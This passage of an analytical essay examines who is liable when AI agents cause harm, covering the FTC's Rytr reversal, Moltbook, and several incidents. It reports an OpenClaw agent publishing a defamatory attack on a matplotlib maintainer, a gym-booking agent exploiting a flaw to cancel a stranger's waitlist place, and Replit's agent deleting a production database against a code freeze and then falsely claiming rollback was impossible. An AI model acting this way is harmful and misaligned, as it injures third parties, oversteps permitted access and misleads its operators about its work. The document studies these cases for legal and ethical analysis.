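The precedents Ferguson cites show that liability can depend on knowledge or intention. In *Waltham Watch*, a clockmaker licensed its trademark to a company that used it to deceive buyers. The clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing. Ferguson found the same principle in copyright law. Sony did not infringe copyright by selling video recorders that people could use to copy broadcasts, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. But the makers of the file-sharing program Grokster could be liable because they distributed it intending to encourage infringement.

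On 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled the ban. Ferguson had become its chairman, and President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts his reasoning. The complaint had mentioned users who generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it had not alleged that anyone published them, or that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had used them to deceive people. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the reversal as a shift from pursuing the tool to pursuing whoever publishes the fake reviews.

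The reversal shows how the FTC now intends to use its powers but does not settle the law. Rytr had settled the original case and then consented to the cancellation, so no court ruled on either theory. A future commission could return to the earlier view.

### The case for a duty to monitor

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) had urged the FTC to approve the settlement, arguing that companies must take reasonable steps to detect and prevent foreseeable misuse of their products. One precedent it cited was the FTC's successful lawsuit against Qchex, which let customers create cheques on any bank account number without adequately checking that the account was theirs. Fraudsters had used the service. In nearly a hundred cases since 2005, the FTC had also held that companies must anticipate how attackers could misuse their systems to obtain consumers' personal information.

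Such a duty is not strict liability. Section 5 treats a practice as unfair only if three conditions hold:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Consumer Reports took the third condition to mean that a company need only adopt precautions that are worth their cost, and that it should do more if its product could cause serious harm or if misuse is especially likely. Rytr's function invented details about experiences that the customer had never described, and Rytr set no limit on the number of reviews. One customer generated thousands for a business whose name matched the customer's email address. In response to the objection that nobody had shown these reviews were published, Consumer Reports said that the law also covers practices "likely" to cause injury.

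Consumer Reports acknowledged that this reasoning is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. ChatGPT wrote ten fake reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington when Consumer Reports asked for them. But anticipating every abuse would cost OpenAI much more than it would cost Rytr, and restrictions might also block useful work. Consumer Reports still thought there was a strong case for "at least some measures".

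Claude Code is closer to ChatGPT than to Rytr's review function, since programmers use it for all kinds of lawful work. Under Ferguson's rule, much would depend on how specific the developer's knowledge had to be. Anthropic already knew that criminals and spies used its models. The New York Times reports that Anthropic said in August 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. If general knowledge were enough, almost any large AI developer could be liable for almost any misuse. But if the developer had to know about the particular customer, Anthropic would probably have been safe from liability until its monitoring flagged the accounts.

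A rule that requires specific knowledge is weak against developers that do not monitor their customers, because they will rarely have any. The words "reason to know" reduce this problem only if they cover what a reasonable check would have revealed. In that case, Ferguson's rule comes close to the duty Consumer Reports wanted. The remaining disagreement is whether a developer must look for misuse before anything has made it suspicious.

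Anthropic monitored its customers. Once it found the campaign, it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and shared technical evidence with other AI developers. It also improved its systems for detecting cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. This response would help Anthropic under either rule, although it could not undo the intrusions that had already succeeded.

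At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the hackers were well resourced and had worked hard to disguise what they were doing. Anthropic has not published enough to judge whether a reasonable developer would have been faster, and there was no agreed standard for comparison. Magaziner suggested that the country should set baseline standards for safeguards on commercial AI. In reply, Royal Hansen of Google described a security framework that Google had released and an industry coalition that shares ways of implementing such standards. Graham proposed government testing of models, more sharing of information about threats, and better tools for defenders, none of which would determine when a developer has to compensate the victims of a customer's attack.

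## Moltbook: posts by AI agents and the people who prompted them

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, where people are welcome only "to observe". The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Moltbook became famous largely because many readers believed that nobody had told the agents what to write, whereas people had clearly picked the targets in the espionage campaign.

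### How a post came about

Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the operator's computer and works with any company's AI model. Moltbook calls the operator the agent's owner. The owner describes the agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md, which the software loads each time the agent starts. OpenClaw's default version begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*).

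To join Moltbook, an agent's owner installs the site's instructions and confirms ownership with a post on X. A scheduler then wakes the agent at set intervals. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), each time the agent wakes, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It looks at recent posts, may comment or write a post of its own, and then stops until the next check.

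Posts could also reach the site in other ways, and readers could not tell them apart:

- The agent woke on schedule and chose what to write.
- The owner told the agent to post, and might have given it the topic or the exact words.
- A person sent text to the site using the agent's access key, without involving an AI model at all.

If a person wrote the text, that person is the author and the agent did nothing. Scheduled posts are harder to attribute, because the owner asked the agent to take part but left the content to it. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls this "delegated agency". Owners decide what their agents believe and how they communicate, but the agents then respond to one another, with results "that no single human directly controls".

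Moltbook's instructions also suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day or start a discussion about life as an agent.

### The first reports

Agents soon began discussing whether they were conscious. On 29 January, one announced that "the Church of Molt is open", with 63 places for prophets. The church's followers became known as Crustafarians. Other posts declared humanity obsolete, promoted cryptocurrencies or proposed private languages.

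Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", a point when AI advances too fast for people to keep up. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. A cryptocurrency launched alongside the site rose by more than 1,800 percent in a day. On 31 January, Fortune (2026) quoted the programmer Simon Willison calling Moltbook "the most interesting place on the internet right now". The article also quoted a warning that the site was creating "a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs" and that coordinated storylines would lead to strange results.

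Li (2026) says in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the media consistently described agents as "deciding" to discuss consciousness and "founding" religions. Such verbs present the agent as the author and leave out the owner. But some outlets were sceptical from the start. On 31 January, 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of the site's agents and post whatever they wanted, and mocked users who had "convinced themselves" that they were watching an uncontrolled experiment.

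### The owners behind the accounts

The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and the site did not check whether a poster was an AI. Wiz concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

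The ratio shows that the number of registrations meant little. It does not show who wrote the posts, because someone with 88 agents could leave all of them to run on schedule. Most registered agents also never took part. Li's collection of posts and comments from the first two weeks contains only 55,932 accounts, less than 4 percent of the 1.5 million. Among agents with public profiles, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 owners, only eight of whom had more than one agent. (They identified owners by their X accounts, so one person with several accounts would count several times.)

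Wiz found that the flaw let outsiders impersonate any agent and edit any existing post, and changed one post to prove it. This makes the early posts even harder to attribute, because the name on one is weak evidence of which agent or owner produced it.

### Using posting times to detect people

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to separate prompted accounts from self-running ones by the timing of their posts. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person might prompt one at any moment. Li measured how much each account's posting intervals varied with the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. If an account posts every four hours on average with a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient is 0.25. Li ignored comments because agents often comment in response to others rather than on schedule.

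Li's collection covers 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts, about 18 percent, had the five posts needed for the test. Li classified them as follows:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of tested accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Self-running | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six popular themes and checked the timing of its author's posts. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after Moltbook closed temporarily because of the security flaw. The site had reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected themes to fade if they depended on human effort.

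| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts after the closure | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
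| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with an account that Li classified as self-running. Li concluded that the posts behind the headlines were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### Problems with the timing test

Irregular timing is poor evidence that a human prompted an agent's posts. Lewis points out that a scheduled agent can decide not to post when it wakes. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its checks, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posted on half its checks would score about 0.71, which Li counts as unclear, even if nobody ever prompted it. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks to count as self-running.

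Moltbook also shortened the recommended interval between checks during the study, from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that posted at every check for five days on the old schedule and five days on the new one would have intervals averaging about 53 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 66 minutes, and would score 1.24. Li's test would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly.

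Technical faults have a similar effect. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their own agents to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes, but sometimes had to restart them by hand and change how often they visited. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running accounts had irregular timing, although many acted at a pace no person could match. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, a median of 0.012 seconds apart.

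Li relied mainly on the closure to validate the test, because neither promotional wording nor the owners' X profiles matched the timing categories. That check is weak too. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the site reopened had irregular timing, and infers that human-operated agents returned first, but elsewhere writes that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. Li also says the closure lasted 44 hours, but the dates in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Lewis quotes posts dated 1 and 2 February, when, according to Li, the site was closed. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that "errors may remain".

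The evidence about themes also has problems. Talk of "my human" fell more sharply than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism, but Li attributes the "my human" posts to the site's suggestions, so a fall in a theme does not show that people had been writing the posts. The site had also suggested discussing life as an agent, which could have prompted much of the talk about consciousness.

Li describes the first consciousness post as being about "error correction" in several fields and considers it likely to be human work. The post appears to be by an agent called Dominus, which Lewis also studied. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody could have typed it in that time, which shows that software posted the comment. But the timing doesn't show who chose the subject of the consciousness post, and Dominus's owner could have told it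 to write about consciousness.

Li's 15.3 percent is therefore better read as a rough minimum for the share of tested accounts that ran on their own, and even that is uncertain because an owner could schedule prompts at regular intervals. The 54.8 percent is not a reliable estimate of human prompting. The agents' logs of their owners' instructions would settle many individual cases, but Li had no confirmed examples of prompted and unprompted posts to check the test against. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues more cautiously that nobody can tell from public posts alone how much came from people and how much from the agents.

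### What the agents did without prompting

Some agents clearly posted without anyone typing for them. One of the three accounts Lewis studied in detail, eudaemon_0, published 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the previous one.

Lewis also traced how an idea spread between agents. An agent called AI-Noon worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, and its instructions included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. On 29 January, it described *isnād*, the chain of narrators through which scholars verify sayings attributed to Muhammad, as an early way of correcting errors in information. eudaemon_0 then applied the term to records of who had written and checked a piece of software. Other accounts went on to use it in more than 4,600 posts and comments, only 34 of which mentioned AI-Noon. The household had shaped AI-Noon's character but probably didn't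 intend its idea to spread across the site.

Most interaction was much more limited than this. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1 percent of the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues, using more data, put the figure at 3.3 percent, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. They also found that 91.4 percent of authors never commented under their own posts. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), agents barely adapted to one another and developed no lasting leaders. These findings are hard to reconcile with early descriptions of Moltbook as a new society.

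Agents that ran without prompts from their owners still took instructions from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after each change. After Moltbook limited what agents could do on their first day, average activity that day fell by 88 percent. Around 1 March, it told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48 percent, although the researchers had only four days of data after the change. Mild advice had less effect. Moltbook had always encouraged agents to vote for good posts, but they largely ignored this until it made voting a step in the checklist.

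These results show that the platform had considerable control over agents it did not own, which matters for responsibility. The airline's website in the Lisbon example only receives the agent's requests, whereas Moltbook also wrote part of the agent's routine and could change it overnight for everyone who used it. If that routine had led agents to cause harm, it would be hard to blame only their owners.

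### How the coverage changed

Coverage became more critical within days. By 2 February, Fortune (2026) had reported Wiz's findings and warned about the site's security. Karpathy now called Moltbook "a dumpster fire". The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote, and a Wired reporter described posing as an agent to post on the site. On 6 February, MIT Technology Review called the episode "AI theater". When Meta bought Moltbook in March, TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the site had gone viral "because of fake posts".

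Lewis argues that the press then overcorrected. News outlets were right to report that people had been behind many of the manifestos and much of the spam, but they ignored Li's other finding, that tens of thousands of agents really had been reading and answering one another. This criticism seems fair, because the first reports credited agents with choices that their owners or the site may have made, while the later label "fake" suggests that a person wrote each post. Both versions mostly left out owners who wrote a character file, switched the agent on and stopped watching.

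### Who answered for posts and leaked data

A copy of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) from January states that "AI agents are responsible for the content they post." Under the same terms, owners were responsible for "monitoring and managing" their agents' behaviour. The first provision resembles the argument Rivers attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Read literally, the terms gave responsibility for the content only to the agents, which cannot be sued, although an owner might still have been at fault for failing to monitor an agent.

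The leak, by contrast, came from the way Moltbook had set up its database. Schlicht said he had not written any of the site's code himself and had directed an AI to do it. Wiz found about 35,000 email addresses, 1.5 million access keys and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained access keys for other companies' services, including OpenAI's. CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook* reports that more than 6,000 of the email addresses belonged to owners. Most of the others probably came from a waiting list for an unreleased product. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of hearing from Wiz.

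Moltbook had said in its privacy policy that it collected and protected this information, and had acknowledged users' rights under European and Californian law. Tech Policy Press argued that even basic legal safeguards covered almost none of the harm such agents could do to their owners.

Meta announced the purchase on 10 March 2026, and Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined its Superintelligence Labs. Within days, the site had new terms, which Digital Today reports deny agents any legal rights and require users to "take full responsibility" for what their agents do. According to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, this includes what agents fail to do. The change closes the gap in the January terms, but it puts all the responsibility on owners even though the site writes part of the agents' routine. The terms bind only the site and its users, so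 somebody whom an agent defamed could still try to sue Meta, and a court would not have to accept how the terms divide responsibility.

Moltbook is still running. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a homepage count of more than 2.8 million agents in February, and by 6 June the count was only about 2.9 million. The site listed about 207,000 of these as verified by a human. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 93 percent had stopped by early March.

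## The AI agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had turned down its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook accounts. Its anonymous operator later said that nobody had told it to write the post. Shambaugh recounts the incident and reprints the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts on his blog.

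### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request" on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and a maintainer accepts the change or closes the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching these volunteers. People paste in some of it, and agents submit the rest.

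The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It offered a small speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a comment on Shambaugh's first post, Willison (2026) notes that the account's profile also displayed the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw.

Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and he had set this issue aside for beginners. Shambaugh says he spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than it would have taken to fix it himself, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted it from a person either.

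The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a post on its own blog, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Cyber Magazine (2026) quotes the post's speculation that the agent's code had "threatened him", that he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom", and that the explanation was "insecurity, plain and simple". The post was about 1,100 words long and, Shambaugh says, contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. It did everything from the pull request to the apology in a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity.

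### Shambaugh's replies and a retracted article

About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post instead of his. He didn't think these readers were foolish. The post was persuasive, and checking every claim in it would have taken far more work than reading it.

He also argued that it made little difference whether a person had prompted the attack, because either way one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. That is a fair point about the danger to future targets, but the difference matters a great deal for blame. Someone who orders an attack is responsible for it in the ordinary way, while someone whose agent attacks unprompted can at least say they never intended it.

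On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the incident that attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had invented them when it could not open the page. Ars took the article down that day. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published two days later, confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The retraction concerned the quotations and casts no doubt on the incident itself.

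Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) reports that Ars Technica then dismissed its senior AI reporter over his role in the article. An AI system had now put out false material about Shambaugh twice in one week. The second time, a publisher with a written AI policy corrected the error and an editor apologised under his own name, but nobody had yet admitted to running MJ Rathbun.

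### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the project as "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

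The operator's main instruction was "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them." The operator also told the agent to set its own scheduled reminders and answer comments on GitHub. It was to blog frequently about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described the supervision as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

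According to the statement, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional". The statement does not explain why the operator then left the agent running for days.

The operator also shared the agent's character file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as "a scientific programming God!" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It contained instructions not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, but also the line "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to defeat its safeguards, and he found none in the file.

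Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 75% | It researched and wrote faster than a person could, apologised afterwards and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator could message the agent at any time and may have invented the statement |
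| A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent's speed shows that software produced the text, but a person could have chosen the target in a one-line message. Shambaugh also notes that the agent and the operator published nearly matching copies of SOUL.md, but the operator could post on the agent's blog, so the copies are not independent. On the other side, his figure for people posing as agents on Moltbook comes from Li's timing test, which cannot reliably tell people from agents. The operator's messages to the agent would probably settle the matter, but only the agent's activity on GitHub is public.

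Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote the instructions that shaped it. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own SOUL.md, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes that look human, and others read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote part of the file and the agent added to it.

### The responsibility gap

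If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, no person decided to attack him. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had anticipated such cases in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know how it will behave and be able to make it behave differently.
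2. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves its maker, so the maker can no longer predict or correct everything it does.
3. The user lacks this control too, because nobody can simply read off what the machine has learned.
4. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.
5. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias drew on Fischer and Ravizza, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later did. He thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered them.

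MJ Rathbun fits Matthias's argument fairly well, although it did not learn as the machines he described did, since its models were presumably fixed while it worked. But it could rewrite the file that defined its identity, and the operator kept changing which model it used. Nobody involved could have predicted that it would write this post about this person.

The usual reply is that the first step requires the wrong kind of control. People can control whether they take a risk even if they can't control how it turns out. Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). A commander who decides whether to send such a weapon has some control over whether it harms anyone, even without choosing its targets. Ayres and Balkin (2024) apply the same thought to law by treating AI programs as technologies that people use, and the people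 who design, deploy and use them as "the real parties in interest".

MJ Rathbun's operator made several such choices. The operator gave the agent a blog and let it publish there unreviewed, accepted or wrote a file urging it not to back down, and told it to stop asking for guidance ("You respond, dont ask me"). That last instruction counts against the operator because the agent's requests were a chance to supervise it. Responsibility can therefore trace back to these choices, as it does to a drunk driver's decision to drink.

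The operator's conduct afterwards is even harder to excuse. Once the agent had reported the reaction to its post, the operator could no longer claim ignorance, and could have taken the post down without understanding how the model worked. From then on, the operator was to blame for leaving it up, whoever had caused the agent to write it.

### Unintended and unforeseeable harm

Legal liability can depend on what the operator intended. Ayres and Balkin warn that if liability turns on intention, people who act through AI programs might escape it, because the programs do not have intentions as humans do. Defamation law shows how this could happen. In the United States, a private person who sues over a false statement generally has to prove at least negligence. An operator who let an agent publish claims about strangers without checking them could well be negligent. But if a court treated Shambaugh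 as a public figure in this dispute, he would have to prove that the operator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An operator who never read the post could say they knew nothing about it. (The remarks about insecurity and fiefdoms might also count as opinion, which would leave Shambaugh to rely on the factual errors.)

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common assumption that AI's unpredictability makes existing liability rules inadequate, and finds that AI disrupts them less than many scholars suppose. This seems right for careless operators, since negligence law already covers people who release unpredictable things. For example, someone who lets a dog off its lead near a playground can be liable without knowing which child it would bite.

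But a person is to blame for taking a risk only if a reasonable person would have noticed it. Few people could have foreseen that an agent would research a volunteer's character because he had closed its pull request, and Shambaugh himself calls the case the first of its kind. The general danger was much easier to see, because an agent with strong opinions, a public blog and no editor was likely to publish something unfair about someone sooner or later. If the operator wrote the combative lines, Shambaugh considers the attack "predictable (even if unintended)". If the agent wrote them, the operator can say that the danger arose later, but the file already contained an open invitation for the agent to change it.

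*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) concentrates on harm that nobody expected. Some of it is still somebody's fault, because they should have expected it. The reply to Matthias covers those cases but leaves two difficulties. First, other people probably ran OpenClaw agents just as carelessly as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and their agents attacked nobody. If blame depends only on the risk a person took, they all deserve as much blame as that operator, which few people would accept.

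The other is harm that a careful operator could not have foreseen. If the operator had tested the agent, reviewed its posts and limited its access, and it had still hurt someone in a way no expert had thought possible, Matthias's conclusion would hold, at least for moral blame. Such cases also occur without AI, as when a well-maintained car crashes and no one is at fault. The law can still make someone pay through strict liability.

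The model developers might share responsibility. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their websites, but MJ Rathbun published its post without resistance. Because the operator switched between models, it would be difficult to establish which company's model had failed and how much that company could have noticed. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees gaps in liability for AI agents generally, and especially for model developers.

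### An Australian gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported an incident that closely resembles the Lisbon example. A man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book him into gym classes. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent told him that it had cancelled the first person's place on the list as a test, and that he was now third.

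The gym's software checked who was asking whenever someone made a booking or joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled. Andrew told the agent to put the person back on the list, but it did not have the authorisation required to join on another customer's behalf. The person would have to rejoin at the end of the queue, and apparently nobody told them. Andrew then had the agent draft an email warning the software's supplier about the flaw, and he approved the draft.

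ABC described the gym case as possibly the first known autonomous cyberattack in Australia, but *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (ABC News, 2026) later reported another intrusion from earlier in the year. "Attack" is a strong word for the gym case, since Andrew had asked for nothing hostile. The reports disagree on the order of events, which affects how far he had prompted the cancellation. The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the place before he asked about moving up. In the account quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Andrew asks first and the agent then reports the cancellation.

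Florian Roth, a security researcher, thought Andrew had invited the problem by asking for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. But Andrew had asked whether it was possible, and people who ask that normally expect an answer before anyone acts. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget pointed out that AI companies advertise agents by showing them booking things. He doubted that users should have to tell an agent not to hack anything when they ask it to book a gym class.

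The Australian law firm Thomson Geer considers foreseeability central to such a case. It advises that an organisation with a duty of care may be liable in negligence if the harm an agent caused was reasonably foreseeable and better design, testing, supervision or safeguards could have reduced it.

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that liability might fall on the user, the agent's designer, the model developer or the operator of the vulnerable system. He said this would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably anticipate and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. He called this an "unknown area of liability in Australia".

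The risk was already known. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, responded to the news the next day by pointing to its existing guidance, which warns that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve a goal (ASD, 2026). The warning makes it harder for a company selling agents to call the cancellation unforeseeable. A gym customer is less likely to have read it, though Andrew's job might lead a court to expect more of him. Precautions were also easy to take. Graham Barlow, a technology journalist, now ends every agent prompt with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before taking any irreversible step.

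Jeannie Paterson, a law professor in Melbourne, has examined how government guidance of this kind affects companies' liability. The University of Melbourne's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants* summarises a talk in which she responded to concerns that AI's unusual features could stop people recovering compensation from developers and deployers. She argued that contract law can deal with harm from AI transactions, and considered how far companies can use contracts to limit their liability for flawed services. Her approach would help Andrew more than the person he displaced, who had no contract with him or with the companies behind his agent. That person might have a claim against the gym, but losing a place on a waiting list would hardly justify a lawsuit.

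Andrew was less careless than MJ Rathbun's operator. He was reading the agent's messages that evening, objected to the cancellation as soon as he learned of it, and reported the flaw. If his agent's act was foreseeable at all, most of the fault probably lies with companies that knew more than he did about agents or the booking software. He also told his story to a journalist, so a claimant would have a lead to follow.

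### Tracing an agent to its owner

Nobody has publicly identified MJ Rathbun's operator. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The operator has paid no damages and answered no questions under oath, so the arguments about blame have had little practical effect.

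GitHub's terms of service already make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for what it does, and require a valid email address, but an email address seldom reveals a name. Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant in the United States and ask a court to order GitHub or the model companies to disclose their records, but courts usually want some evidence for a claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. A volunteer is unlikely to pay for such a case over a blog post. Professional bodies can identify the people responsible more easily because they know who their members are, while open-source projects accept work from strangers. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents started taking actuarial exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them.

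Several researchers have proposed ways to identify AI agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues suggest attaching an identifier to each running instance of an AI system. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extend the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A user would give the agent a digital credential recording who authorised it and what it may do, and a website could check the credential before letting the agent act.

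Such a credential could work like a car's number plate, which the authorities can trace to the registered owner but most passers-by can't. A trusted company could hold the identity of the agent's owner and release it under a court order. This would preserve some of the anonymity that many people online have good reasons to want.

The main weakness is that operators can leave the identifier out. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer, so no company has to approve each copy. GitHub could refuse agents without credentials, but an operator could then pass the agent off as a human programmer, and GitHub would have to detect it. Identification is therefore likely to work best on sites that already verify their users, as banks do, and worst on sites that let anyone join under an invented name.

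Limits on permissions would have been more useful in the gym case, where the agent's owner was never in doubt. A company called Arcade sells software that sits outside the agent and checks each request against what the agent's user is allowed to do. Such a check could have blocked the cancellation of a stranger's place even though the gym's own software did not. It would have helped Shambaugh less, because MJ Rathbun was allowed to publish on its own blog. An identifier would help him because a court would know whom to order to produce the agent's logs, which could show whether the operator had asked for the attack.

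## Two coding agents that deleted production databases

MJ Rathbun and the gym agent harmed people outside the operator's business. Coding agents, which write and run code, can also harm the operator. In July 2025 and April 2026, two of them deleted production databases, which hold the live data that a company's software depends on. Both agents had received written instructions meant to prevent such damage, but their permissions still let them delete the data.

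### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit runs a service that lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a forum for the software industry, had been testing it for nine days when the agent deleted his production database. The Greek Courier (2025), a blog, reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

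Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent also wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The deletion broke both rules. But the freeze seems to have existed only as text given to the model, and the agent could reach the live data while working on the development version.

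The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. If he had believed this, he might have lost the data for good. LatestLY quotes his later post that "the rollback did work", and The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, according to which a rollback includes "any database changes". Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

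The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, according to Tom's Hardware, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Such answers are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates explanations of its conduct the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

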